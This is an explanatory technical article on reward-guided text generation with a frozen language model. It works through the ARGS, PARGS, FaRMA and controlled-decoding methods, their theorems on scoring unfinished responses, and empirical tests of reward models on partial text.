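# Agustinus Kristiadi and colleagues on tokenwise reward-guided text generation

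## How a reward model can steer a frozen language model

Reward-guided text generation brings a language model's answers closer to what people prefer while keeping the model's weights frozen. A second, usually smaller network, the reward model, gives a piece of text a single score for how much people would like it. At each step of writing, that score raises or lowers the chance of each possible next word. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, changes the language model's weights. With reward guidance, one reward model can in principle steer many language models.

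Reward models mostly learn from people's judgements of finished answers, but a guided generator needs scores for unfinished ones, which may be only five or fifty words long. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that if a reward model is trained only on finished answers, its scores for unfinished ones have no reliable meaning. They proposed training it on unfinished answers too. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in that solution and proposed a different reward model.

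### The two papers and their authors

Ahmad Rashid is first author of both papers. The first paper's other authors are Ruotian Wu and Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo, Julia Grosse of the University of Tübingen, and Agustinus Kristiadi, then at the Vector Institute in Canada. A footnote lists Kristiadi and Poupart as equal supervisors. According to Rashid's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026), which Poupart supervised, Rashid had the original idea, wrote the paper, and designed and ran the experiments. Wu helped with code and experiments, Grosse gave feedback, and Kristiadi and Poupart gave feedback and helped with editing.

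The group posted the first version in June 2024, and Rashid and colleagues presented it that year at FM-Wild, a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The group revised it in February and September 2025, and according to Rashid, the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) published the paper in 2025. The follow-up appeared at ICML 2025, without Grosse and with two new authors, Rongqi Fan and Hongliang Li. Rashid and Wu are joint first authors who contributed equally, and each came up with parts of the algorithm. Kristiadi again contributed feedback and editing.

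Kristiadi was a postdoctoral fellow at Vector from February 2023 to June 2025, working with Poupart and Alán Aspuru-Guzik, and then became an assistant professor at Western University. His *Resume*, updated in February 2026, lists neither paper among his selected works. Western University's staff profile, *Agustinus Kristiadi*, gives his research focus as probabilistic machine learning and measuring how uncertain a model is. Neither page gives his own opinion on reward-guided generation, so the arguments are best attributed to the group.

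### From preference pairs to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far (the prefix), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token, appends it to the prefix and repeats. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed at the step when it was picked. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy.

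To learn what people like, researchers collect preference pairs: a prompt x, a response y_w that a person preferred, and a response y_l that the person rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons, connects these choices to scores. If r(y|x) is the score of response y, then

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(y_w|x) − r(y_l|x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response an even chance of winning, a one-point lead gives a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(y_w|x) − r(y_l|x)) over all the pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change it. In the standard version, both scores are for complete responses.

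Reward models are noisy even when they score complete responses. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, trained one on HH-RLHF, a dataset with 112,000 training examples in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. On held-out pairs, its scores matched the crowd workers' choices 74.58 percent of the time.

### What fine-tuning aims for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a score to retrain the language model. Call the original model the reference model, π_ref. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

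E[r(y|x)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over responses drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from π_ref: it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty is there. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

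The best policy has a closed form:

π(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) π_ref(y|x) exp(β r(y|x)), or π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(β r(y|x)) for short.

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(β r(y|x)) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a line of algebra. Call the policy in the formula π_RLHF. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective into (1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_RLHF). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_RLHF. So the ideal policy reweights the reference model's answers: with β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e, about 2.7. (The symbol is a trap for anyone who reads the papers side by side. Rafailov and colleagues weight the penalty by β, which gives exp(r/β). Rashid and colleagues weight it by 1/β, so for them a larger β means more reward and more drift.)

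Sampling from this formula directly is infeasible because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^450 responses of 100 tokens. Fine-tuning avoids computing this sum. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples responses from the model, scores them, and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rewrites the reward in terms of π and π_ref, so Z(x) cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. It then trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

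Either way, someone must update the weights of a large model or a copy of it, and Rashid and colleagues say the computing power this takes is prohibitively costly for most users. PPO also requires sampling from the model throughout training. Khanov and colleagues point out that a developer who changes the reward model must run PPO again.

PPO does have the advantage that the reward model need not score incomplete responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the KL penalty at every token but gave the reward once, for the finished response. Best-of-N, the simplest method that leaves the language model frozen, also scores only complete responses. It generates N of them and keeps the one with the highest score.

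### The ARGS rule

Khanov and colleagues moved the reward inside the writing process. Their method, Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (ARGS), gives each candidate for the next token the score

score(token) = log π_ref(token | x, prefix) + β r(prefix + token | x).

The first term is the log probability the frozen model assigns to the candidate token. The second is the reward model's score for the text so far plus that token, multiplied by β. The greedy version picks the candidate with the highest total. The sampling version draws a token with probability proportional to the exponential of the total, π_ref(token | x, prefix) exp(β r(prefix + token | x)).

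Take three candidates with β = 1.

| Candidate | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.154, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fifth. Token A was the most likely of the three and is now the least likely. Greedy selection would pick B, a compromise between the language model's probabilities and the reward model's scores. Raising β to 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, which makes C the most likely, while setting β to 0 restores the original ones. As in the Bradley-Terry loss, only differences between scores matter, so the reference probabilities would not change if the reward model gave all three extended prefixes the same score, whether 0 or 50.

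The expression has the same form as the RLHF solution, but with one token in place of a whole response. The normalising sum is now easy to compute because it runs over a vocabulary instead of every possible text. In practice, ARGS shortens the sum further by scoring only the k most likely tokens under the language model. Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 and a reward weight of 1.5 in their main tests, on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The reward model still has to run on every candidate token at every step.

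The ARGS formula resembles the RLHF policy but is not derived from it. The exponential in the RLHF policy contains the reward for a complete response, while the one in ARGS contains the score of a partial response, from a reward model trained only on complete ones. Whether generating text token by token this way comes close to the RLHF policy depends on what the partial-response scores mean, and Rashid and colleagues argue that they can be arbitrary.

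ARGS raised average reward on the HH-RLHF test prompts by 19.56 percent over greedy decoding, and GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated the ARGS response at least as good in 64.33 percent of comparisons. The reward gain should be discounted somewhat, since the same reward model guided the generation and scored the responses. A more telling result is that average reward rose and then fell as Khanov and colleagues increased the weight on prefix scores. They suspected that a high weight favours short-term reward. Misleading prefix scores could explain the fall, but so could text too incoherent for the reward model to judge well, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

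Researchers still use the rule as a point of comparison. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) includes the greedy version among its baselines, and *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026), a paper on grammatical error correction, compares ARGS with both methods that Rashid and colleagues proposed.

### Other ways to score a prefix

When Rashid and colleagues wrote their critique in 2024, two other methods already trained a model specifically to score prefixes. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) used the same kind of weighted sum as ARGS at each step but trained the reward model differently. Their data were whole texts, each with a label between 0 and 1, for instance for how toxic a comment was. They trained the model to predict the final label from every prefix, using a squared-error loss that weighted the prefix of length t in proportion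 to t. In a text of four tokens the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the same error adds four times as much to the loss after the last token as after the first.

A model that minimises this loss gives each prefix roughly the average label of the training texts that begin that way. The prefix scores therefore have a definite meaning, which makes part of Rashid and colleagues' critique imprecise. They describe the method as distilling a full-sequence reward model (training a new model to reproduce an existing one's scores), and at one point they group it with ARGS as learning only from preferences over full sequences. Deng and Raffel's experiments used neither an existing reward model nor preference pairs. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on about two million comments with human toxicity ratings, and on product and film reviews for sentiment, and included every prefix in the loss. Rashid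 and colleagues' claim that a squared error on labels is less closely connected to RLHF than the Bradley-Terry loss is better supported. Deng and Raffel left harder goals, such as getting a model to follow instructions, to future work.

Controlled decoding, from Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, starts with a reward model for finished responses and works backwards. The score of a prefix is the reward that the reference model would earn on average if it wrote the rest:

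V(x, prefix) = E[r(prefix + completion | x)], with completions drawn from π_ref.

If three quarters of the reference model's completions of a prefix would earn a reward of 2 and the rest would earn −2, the prefix's value is the average, 1. Computing this average for each candidate would require generating many completions at every step, so Mudgal and colleagues train a prefix scorer to predict it.

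"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" gives two ways to train a prefix scorer. In CD-FUDGE, which adapts an earlier method called FUDGE, the reference model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final reward from each prefix by minimising squared error. This is close to Deng and Raffel's recipe, but uses the reference model's responses instead of human-labelled text. CD-Q trains the scorer without generating new responses. It uses the fact that a prefix's value must equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Training pushes the scorer towards this equality at every unfinished prefix, and towards the actual reward where a response ends.

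Rashid and colleagues object that each new language model needs a newly trained scorer, because V is an average over one particular model's completions. That follows from the definition of V, but it may matter less in practice. Mudgal and colleagues report that the benefits of their prefix scorer carried over, without further tuning, to a language model it had not been trained for.

At generation time, the program samples each token with probability proportional to π_ref(token | x, prefix) exp(λ V(x, prefix + token)), where λ plays the role of β. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is the unique optimal policy for a tokenwise objective that weighs the expected gain in V from the next token against the KL divergence at that token alone. Unlike the RLHF objective, this one values each prefix as if the unguided reference model would write the rest, when the guided sampler will actually write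 it. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one behind RLHF and DPO. Their prefix scores have a clear meaning, but sampling with them does not reproduce the RLHF policy.

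## What the proofs show about scoring unfinished text

In Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on finished responses may give unfinished ones arbitrary scores. This is the basis of their argument against ARGS.

### What the full-sequence loss leaves open

Their proof splits the reward for a response into a reward for each token. A prefix's score is the sum of its token rewards so far, and the response's score is the sum of all of them. Training constrains the full sums, but infinitely many sets of token rewards have the same full sums and different partial ones. This follows more directly from the loss, which compares finished responses and has no term for any prefix. A reward model that minimises the loss would still minimise it if its score for one unfinished sentence changed from 3 to −50.

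Rashid and colleagues describe a reward model that assigns the whole reward to the last token and none to earlier tokens. Every prefix then scores zero, so a generator using these scores follows the reference model until the final token. Suppose the reference model opens half its answers with "Yes" and half with "No", and that "Yes" answers receive a reward of 2 and "No" answers receive 0. With β = 1, the RLHF policy would open with "Yes" 88 percent of the time. The generator does so only 50 percent of the time, because the reward on the last token comes too late to change the opening. Theorem 1 allows worse cases. If the prefix "Yes" scored −2 instead of 0, the generator would open with "Yes" 12 percent of the time.

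(The paper describes the unguided sampler as the RLHF policy for this reward model, which is a slip. The RLHF policy depends only on the rewards of finished responses, so it would still choose "Yes" 88 percent of the time. The tokenwise rule is what fails.)

The word "may" in Theorem 1 is important because the theorem shows only that the loss doesn't guarantee sensible scores for prefixes. The proof treats a reward model as a table with one entry for every possible text, where each entry can be set independently. A neural network uses the same weights to score a finished answer and that answer without its last word, so training on one affects the score of the other. A real reward model could therefore give prefixes sensible scores without ever training on them, and whether real models fail to do so has to be measured.

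### Labels for unfinished answers

The proposed fix, Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling (PARGS), adds the missing terms to the loss. For every length i, it compares the first i tokens of the preferred response with the first i tokens of the rejected one:

L_i = −E[log σ(r(first i tokens of y_w | x) − r(first i tokens of y_l | x))].

Each prefix gets the same label as the response it came from. The group pads the shorter response to the length of the longer one. Generation then uses the same weighted sum as ARGS, but with the new reward model.

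The labels that prefixes inherit from full responses are crude. If a person preferred "The capital of Australia is Canberra" to "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the two prefixes are identical until the last word, so their scores are always equal and the comparison has no effect on training before that point. When responses differ from the start, a good opening with a bad ending is labelled as losing from its first token. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people find unfinished texts hard to compare and that most datasets contain no such judgements. They interpret the label as recording which prefix came from the winning response.

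With enough data, the errors in individual labels average out to something definite. Lemma 2 describes the result for unlimited preference data and a sufficiently flexible reward model:

σ(r(prefix 1 | x) − r(prefix 2 | x)) = P(a response beginning with prefix 1 beats a response beginning with prefix 2).

If responses in the dataset that start with the first prefix beat those that start with the second three times out of four, the two prefixes' scores should differ by log 3, about 1.1. The proof uses the standard fact that predicting the true probability minimizes expected log loss. This result answers the problem raised by Theorem 1, since prefix scores are now constrained.

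The lemma allows the two prefixes to have different lengths, but the loss only compares prefixes of equal length. This doesn't matter during generation, where every candidate extends the same prefix by one token. A bigger practical difference is that those candidates differ only in their last token, whereas the pairs in a preference dataset usually diverge early. Unlimited data would include both kinds of pairs, but real data mostly contain pairs that diverge early.

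Lemma 2 also requires the dataset's prefix preferences to fit the Bradley-Terry form, which neither more data nor a more flexible model can ensure. A reward model gives each prefix one score, so the preferences it predicts cannot be circular. The actual preferences between prefixes can be, even when the finished responses have a consistent ranking. Suppose nine finished responses are ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the better one wins every comparison. Prefix A leads equally often to responses 2, 4 and 9, prefix B to 1, 6 and 8, and prefix C to 3, 5 and 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. No three scores can reproduce these preferences. Training would give all three prefixes the same score and predict a 50 percent win rate for each comparison, a small error here because the true rate is about 56 percent.

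### A ratio of two policies

Rashid and colleagues next relate the generated text to RLHF. Let π_i be the RLHF policy for texts of exactly i tokens, so that π_i(text | x) ∝ π_ref(text | x) exp(β r(text | x)). Theorem 3 concerns a generator that uses a reward model trained with the prefix loss. When it picks token number i, its probabilities satisfy

π(token | x, prefix) ∝ π_i(prefix + token | x) / π_(i−1)(prefix | x).

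The proof starts from the sampling rule, π_ref(token | x, prefix) exp(β r(prefix + token | x)), and divides it by exp(β r(prefix | x)). The divisor is the same for every candidate token, so the probabilities don't change. Replacing π_ref(token | x, prefix) with π_ref(prefix + token | x) / π_ref(prefix | x) then makes the numerator of the whole expression proportional to π_i and the denominator proportional to π_(i−1).

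This algebra doesn't use prefix training. The ratio holds for any function r, whether it comes from PARGS, a reward model trained only on finished responses, or a random number generator. It holds even for a reward model that is zero until the last token. In that case π_i and π_(i−1) both equal the reference model's distribution over short texts, and the ratio is the reference model's next-token probability. So Theorem 3 can't be a reason to prefer PARGS to ARGS, although the PARGS loss is one of its stated conditions, and the case for the fix depends on Lemma 2.

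Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) had already derived a ratio of the same form in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their result has the proper generality because it holds for any given set of prefix scores. Rashid and colleagues note the similarity.

Theorem 3 helps explain tokenwise guidance. The prefix is fixed when the generator picks a token, so the theorem's denominator is constant and the generator picks as the policy π_i would. That policy treats the score of the extended prefix as a final reward, as if the response ended there. A 100-token response therefore comes from 100 different policies, one for each prefix length.

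The RLHF policy for finished responses has to look ahead instead. Its probability for the next token is the total probability of all the responses that continue from that token, which the closed form turns into

π_RLHF(token | x, prefix) ∝ π_ref(token | x, prefix) × E[exp(β r(finished response | x))],

where the expectation runs over the reference model's completions of the prefix plus that token. Like Z(x), this is a sum over exponentially many texts, which is why Rashid and colleagues call their ratio policy a necessary tradeoff. "Necessary" is too strong. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, but a network can learn to estimate it, and Zhao and colleagues train networks to do that.

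### When the best answer has a weak prefix

In their follow-up, Rashid and colleagues examined PARGS in the same way and gave a counterexample with only three comparisons. The best answer begins with prefix A and beats a response that begins with prefix B, but two other responses that begin with A lose their comparisons. Prefix A has won one comparison out of three, so by Lemma 2 its chance of being preferred is 1/3 and its score is lower than B's by log 2, about 0.7. If the reference model gives both prefixes equal probability, greedy decoding always picks B and never reaches the best answer. Sampling with β = 1 picks A a third of the time, compared with half the time without guidance.

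How serious this is depends on how well the generator finishes the response. B is the sensible choice if the rest will be of typical quality, because most responses that begin with A lose, but A is better if the generator can reliably find the best ending. PARGS also counts wins without regard to their size. Once the best response beginning with A beats its rival every time, improving it further would not raise A's score.

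Controlled decoding accounts for the size of rewards, but the follow-up also gives a counterexample to it. One prefix has two equally likely completions, with rewards of 6 and −6, while another always leads to a reward of 4. The first prefix has an average reward of 0, so controlled decoding favours the second and misses the response with a reward of 6. Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix's value shouldn't depend on how likely the reference model is to complete it well or badly.

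Their new method, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best completion:

V(x, prefix) = max r(prefix + completion | x), over all completions.

In the example, the first prefix is worth 6, which is higher than the 4 it is compared with. In the PARGS example, the prefix of the best answer scores highest, however many bad responses share it. FaRMA trains with two losses: the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses, and a loss that pulls each prefix's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. CD-Q has the same structure but uses an average instead of the maximum. If the second loss reaches zero everywhere, the reward of the best response passes back, one token at a time, to every prefix that leads to it.

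The guarantee follows from the definition. The candidate with the highest value has some completion whose reward is at least as high as any completion of the other candidates would get. A generator that had exact values and always took the highest-valued token would therefore produce the highest-reward response. The guarantee doesn't hold if the generator also weighs the reference model's probabilities, as reward-guided generation does, or if a network has learned the values imperfectly.

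### Whether the reference model should matter

The closed form of the RLHF policy provides a test of the claim that prefix values should ignore the reference model. Take the expectation in the exact token rule, then its logarithm, and divide by β. The result is a prefix value on the same scale as the rewards:

V_β(x, prefix) = (1/β) log E[exp(β r(prefix + completion | x))], with completions drawn from π_ref.

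Sampling each token in proportion to π_ref(token | x, prefix) exp(β V_β(x, prefix + token)) reproduces the RLHF policy. This follows from the closed form, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, state an equivalent formula as a theorem, which they credit to earlier work. They start from an objective that penalises KL divergence at every token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that, without discounting, these penalties add up to the divergence over the full sequence, so this objective agrees with the RLHF objective.

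The completions in V_β come from π_ref, so changing the reference model generally changes the prefix values. This dependence is unavoidable if the goal is the RLHF policy. The sampling rule also includes π_ref as a separate factor, but that factor covers only the next token.

V_β lies between the average and the maximum. It approaches controlled decoding's average as β falls towards zero, and FaRMA's maximum, taken over the completions that the reference model can produce, as β grows. The follow-up's example illustrates both limits. The table gives the value of the risky prefix, which ends in 6 or −6, under each rule. It also gives the chance that a sampler picks this prefix over the one that always ends in 4, if the reference model gives the two prefixes equal probability.

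| Rule | Value at β = 1 | Chance at β = 1 | Value at β = 0.1 | Chance at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (controlled decoding) | 0 | 2% | 0 | 40% |
| Exact RLHF | 5.3 | 79% | 1.7 | 44% |
| Maximum (FaRMA) | 6 | 88% | 6 | 55% |

The exact rule ranks the risky prefix as better at β = 1, as FaRMA does, and as worse at β = 0.1, as controlled decoding does. The ranking switches at a β of about 0.34.

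The exact value is the expected reward when guidance continues to the end, minus a penalty for the steering required. At β = 1, the RLHF policy turns an even chance of a reward of 6 or −6 into a near-certain 6, and the penalty is log 2, or 0.7, which leaves 5.3. At β = 0.1, guidance is weaker and steering is penalized more heavily, so the expected reward is 3.2 and the penalty is 1.5, which leaves 1.7. Controlled decoding omits the later guidance from this calculation, and FaRMA omits the penalty.

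The gap between the maximum and the exact value can be large. Suppose the reference model would write the completion worth 6 only one time in a hundred, and the one worth −6 otherwise. FaRMA's value is still 6, but at β = 1 the exact value falls to 1.4, well below the certain 4. In general, the maximum can exceed the exact value by up to (1/β) log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of writing the best completion. If that completion has 50 tokens and each has a probability of one half, the limit is about 35 points at β = 1. Other good completions would narrow the gap, sometimes greatly, but an even chance of the best ending is an unusually favorable case for the maximum.

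A maximum over every possible completion may also fail to distinguish between prefixes. In a maths problem where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, almost any unfinished solution has some correct completion, since the text can always acknowledge a mistake and start again. Nearly every prefix would then score 1, and an exact version of FaRMA's target would give almost no guidance. A trained network's scores will not account for every such completion, so they may be more useful than the target they approximate.

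Zhou and colleagues use an example much like the follow-up's but draw the opposite conclusion. One branch of a decision tree always gives a reward of 0.1, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. Controlled decoding compares the average rewards, 0.1 and 0.05, and moves towards the first branch as β, the weight on reward, grows. The exact rule favours the second branch once β passes about 1.4 and, as β grows further, ends up always choosing the path with reward 1. Their remedy keeps the reference model in the calculation. A guided model starts each response, the reference model finishes it, and a network learns to predict the whole distribution of final rewards from each prefix. That distribution doesn't depend on β, so one network can supply V_β for a range of weights.

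On MATH, a set of competition problems, Q♯ raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 43.9 to 46.7 percent, while controlled decoding reached 45.3. The KL divergence from the reference model was 8.7 for Q♯ and 26.8 for controlled decoding. The accuracy gap is weak evidence about the choice of prefix value, since Zhou and colleagues also changed the loss and the way they collected data. In a separate check on validation problems, replacing their loss with squared error alone lowered accuracy by 2 points. Also, when rewards are only 0 or 1, the average and the exact value both rise with the chance of a correct answer, so they rank prefixes in the same order. They differ in how strongly they shift the model toward higher-ranked prefixes, which is consistent with the similar accuracy and very different KL divergence.

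The follow-up's claim is easier to defend if the goal is to maximize reward rather than match the RLHF policy. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, show that even the ideal RLHF policy inherits the reference model's biases. With β = 1, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another but is ten times less likely under the reference model is still less likely under the ideal policy, because the 2 points multiply its relative odds by only 7.4. They treat this as a fault and try to correct it by choosing tokens according to how much preference training raised their probability. But they exclude tokens that are too unlikely under the fine-tuned model, because choosing without that limit typically produces degenerate text.

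## Direct tests of reward models on unfinished text

Theorem 1 does not establish whether ordinary reward models misjudge prefixes in practice. Several groups have tested this, but against different standards. Some compared a reward model's scores for two prefixes with a reader's opinion of them, some with people's preference between the finished responses, and some only with the score the same model later gave the whole text.

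### Forty pairs of summaries

Rashid and colleagues describe a small test in an appendix to the 2024 paper. They drew 40 examples at random from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with two summaries each. They cut ten summary pairs to 25 percent of their length, ten to 50 percent and ten to 75 percent, and left ten whole. Two people picked the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete, or marked a tie. After removing the ties, the group checked how often a full-sequence reward model scored the chosen summary higher.

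| Length shown | Agreement | Largest count that fits ten pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| 50% | 43% | 3 of 7 | 10–82% |
| 75% | 50% | 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| 100% | 80% | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |

The pattern is what Theorem 1 would lead one to fear, with coin-flip agreement on every cut text and good agreement on whole ones. But the intervals overlap almost entirely, and the last one includes 50 percent, so the test doesn't even establish that the reward model beats chance on finished summaries. If the true agreement rate were the same for whole summaries and for those cut to a quarter, a gap this large in this direction would still turn up about one time in six. Telling 50 percent from 80 percent reliably would take about 40 pairs at each length. (If the group counted each judge's verdict separately, 43 percent could also be 6 of 14. Two verdicts on the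 same pair are not independent, though, so this adds less evidence than the doubled count suggests.)

Low agreement could also come from the judges. A quarter of a short summary may be only a few words, and the appendix doesn't report how often the two judges agreed. The group also didn't run the PARGS reward model on the same pairs, so the test can't show that training on prefixes would have helped.

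### Predicting the winner from the first words

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a larger measurement in *From Outcomes to Processes* and reached much the same diagnosis as Rashid and colleagues, without citing them. Xie and colleagues call the problem a "granularity mismatch" between training and use, and set two requirements for a better reward model. Score consistency means that if one finished response scores at least as high as another, its prefix must score at least as high as the other's prefix at every length. Preference consistency means that prefix scores should match what people would prefer when judging the prefixes themselves.

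On HH-RLHF, they counted how often an ordinary reward model gave the higher score to the prefix of the response that people had preferred. It did so for 57 percent of pairs at 5 tokens and 60 percent at 50 tokens. Xie and colleagues compare these figures with an ideal of 100 percent, which is the wrong standard because the people who chose the winner had read the whole response, and the deciding words often come after the prefix ends. Even on complete responses, the ARGS reward model matched the human choice only about 75 percent of the time. The winner's prefix must also score strictly higher, so any pair with identical prefixes counts as a failure.

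Full score consistency would be undesirable because it would force too many ties. Suppose two responses begin with prefix A and score 3 and 1, while a third begins with prefix B and scores 2. Consistency requires A to score at least as high as B because 3 is greater than 2, and B to score at least as high as A because 2 is greater than 1, so the two prefixes must tie. Most openings can lead to both good and bad endings, so a perfectly consistent reward model would tie nearly all of them and give a tokenwise generator no basis for choosing among them. Xie and colleagues prove that score consistency leads greedy search to the best response, but their proof overlooks these ties.

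Their measurement of preference consistency is more favourable to ordinary reward models. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 served as judges in place of human readers, and the reward models agreed with them on more than 65 percent of prefix pairs at every length tested. That is well short of reliable, but arbitrary scores would be unlikely to produce it. At 5 tokens, the judges' preferences matched the label of the finished response less than 45 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that inherited labels can conflict with the content of a prefix. Identical openings may explain part of the low figure, because the judges could declare a tie only when two texts were the same, and the formula would count that tie as a mismatch.

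Their remedy, SPRM, starts from the same loss as PARGS, applied to preference pairs cut at random lengths. It then scores the two prefixes with a second, full-sequence reward model and discards the pair if the scores contradict the inherited label. Pairs with a larger score gap get more weight, so a pair whose scores differ by 2 counts about twice as much as one whose scores barely differ. After this training, agreement with the full-response label was above 55 percent at 5 tokens and reached 64.7 percent at 50 tokens for the largest model. Training aimed at this measure gained about five points at 50 tokens and little or nothing at 5, which suggests that training can't remove much of the shortfall from 100 percent.

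The most awkward result for PARGS comes from the version that has no second reward model and, like PARGS, trains only on inherited labels. Xie and colleagues used each reward model to guide Llama models with greedy ARGS, and GPT-4 compared the guided answers with unguided ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that the guided answer won or tied.

| Reward model guiding ARGS | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3, 8B |
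|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full-sequence | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| Retrained on inherited labels alone | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| SPRM | 57.0% | 55.3% |

Xie and colleagues found that retraining on inherited labels alone made guidance worse than leaving the reward model unchanged. Rashid and colleagues report the opposite in their own comparisons. Xie and colleagues drew their prefixes from only a fifth of the HH-RLHF training pairs, so a lack of variety may have hurt the retrained model. The recovery under SPRM suggests that a full-sequence reward model's scores for prefixes are not arbitrary, because SPRM uses those scores to filter the pairs. If they were arbitrary, filtering would amount to discarding pairs at random, and it is hard to see why that would help.

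### The case for ordinary reward models

The most direct defence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*. They argue that the accuracy of a prefix score depends mainly on where the text is cut. Their method, CARDS, generates a response in short segments and runs the reward model only at the end of each. Uncertainty about the next token is usually low in the middle of a phrase and higher where a new one begins, so CARDS ends a segment when the entropy of the language model's next-token distribution passes a threshold. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model the threshold was 3.0, roughly equivalent to an even choice among 20 tokens. Most segments were shorter than 20 tokens, and the method cuts off any that reach a limit such as 32.

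Li and colleagues then tested an ordinary reward model on HH-RLHF responses cut at these points. Its accuracy was closer to its accuracy on full responses than was the accuracy of two other methods for scoring partial text. One method has the language model evaluate itself, and the other derives a reward from the probabilities of a DPO-trained model. Scores for rejected responses stayed low even when the reward model saw only the first half of the segments. The score of a prefix also correlated strongly with the score of the full response, more strongly than when responses were cut in other ways. The pattern was the same with a second reward model on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset.

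The exact placement of the cuts seems to matter little. GPT-4 rated the answers 7.80 out of 10 when Li and colleagues ended segments at full stops, and 7.66 when they used the entropy rule. This fits their broader claim that a reward model works adequately on text that stops at a natural break.

They go further and suggest that at such breaks the reward model approximates V, the average reward that controlled decoding uses to score a prefix. Their finding that longer prefixes of the same response tended to score higher counts against this. When the reference model is writing, the value of a prefix equals the average value of its extensions, so V should stay level on average as the text gets longer. A score that climbs steadily is therefore not V, though it may still rank prefixes of equal length correctly. CARDS allows for the climb by raising its acceptance threshold as the response grows.

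Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, found that rewards for unfinished text can predict final rewards even when the text is cut at fixed lengths rather than at natural breaks. Their method, AdaSearch, writes up to 128 tokens in four blocks of 32, samples several candidates for each block and keeps the one with the highest reward. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the correlation between the reward after the first block and the final reward was 0.51, and after the third block it was 0.97. Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings order a pair the same way, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Barring ties, the early reward put 71 percent of pairs in the same order as the final reward after one block and 92 percent after three. Quamar and colleagues call their scorer a process reward model, a term for models trained to judge intermediate steps, but for the HH-RLHF tests they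 used a general-purpose DeBERTa model trained on human preference data, so the result is relevant to ordinary reward models.

### What a correlation leaves out

The figure of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because the two scores cover mostly the same text. After three blocks, the reward model has been given 96 of at most 128 tokens. If a response had already ended by then, its two scores would be identical.

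Differences between prompts can also produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose every score is the sum of a part that depends on the prompt, with variance 9, and a part that depends on the response, with variance 1. If the early score has the correct prompt part but independent noise of variance 1 in place of the response part, the correlation across prompts would still be 9/10. But the early score would be useless for choosing between continuations of one prompt, which is the only choice a generator makes. Quamar and colleagues don't say whether they computed their correlations within each prompt or across all 50.

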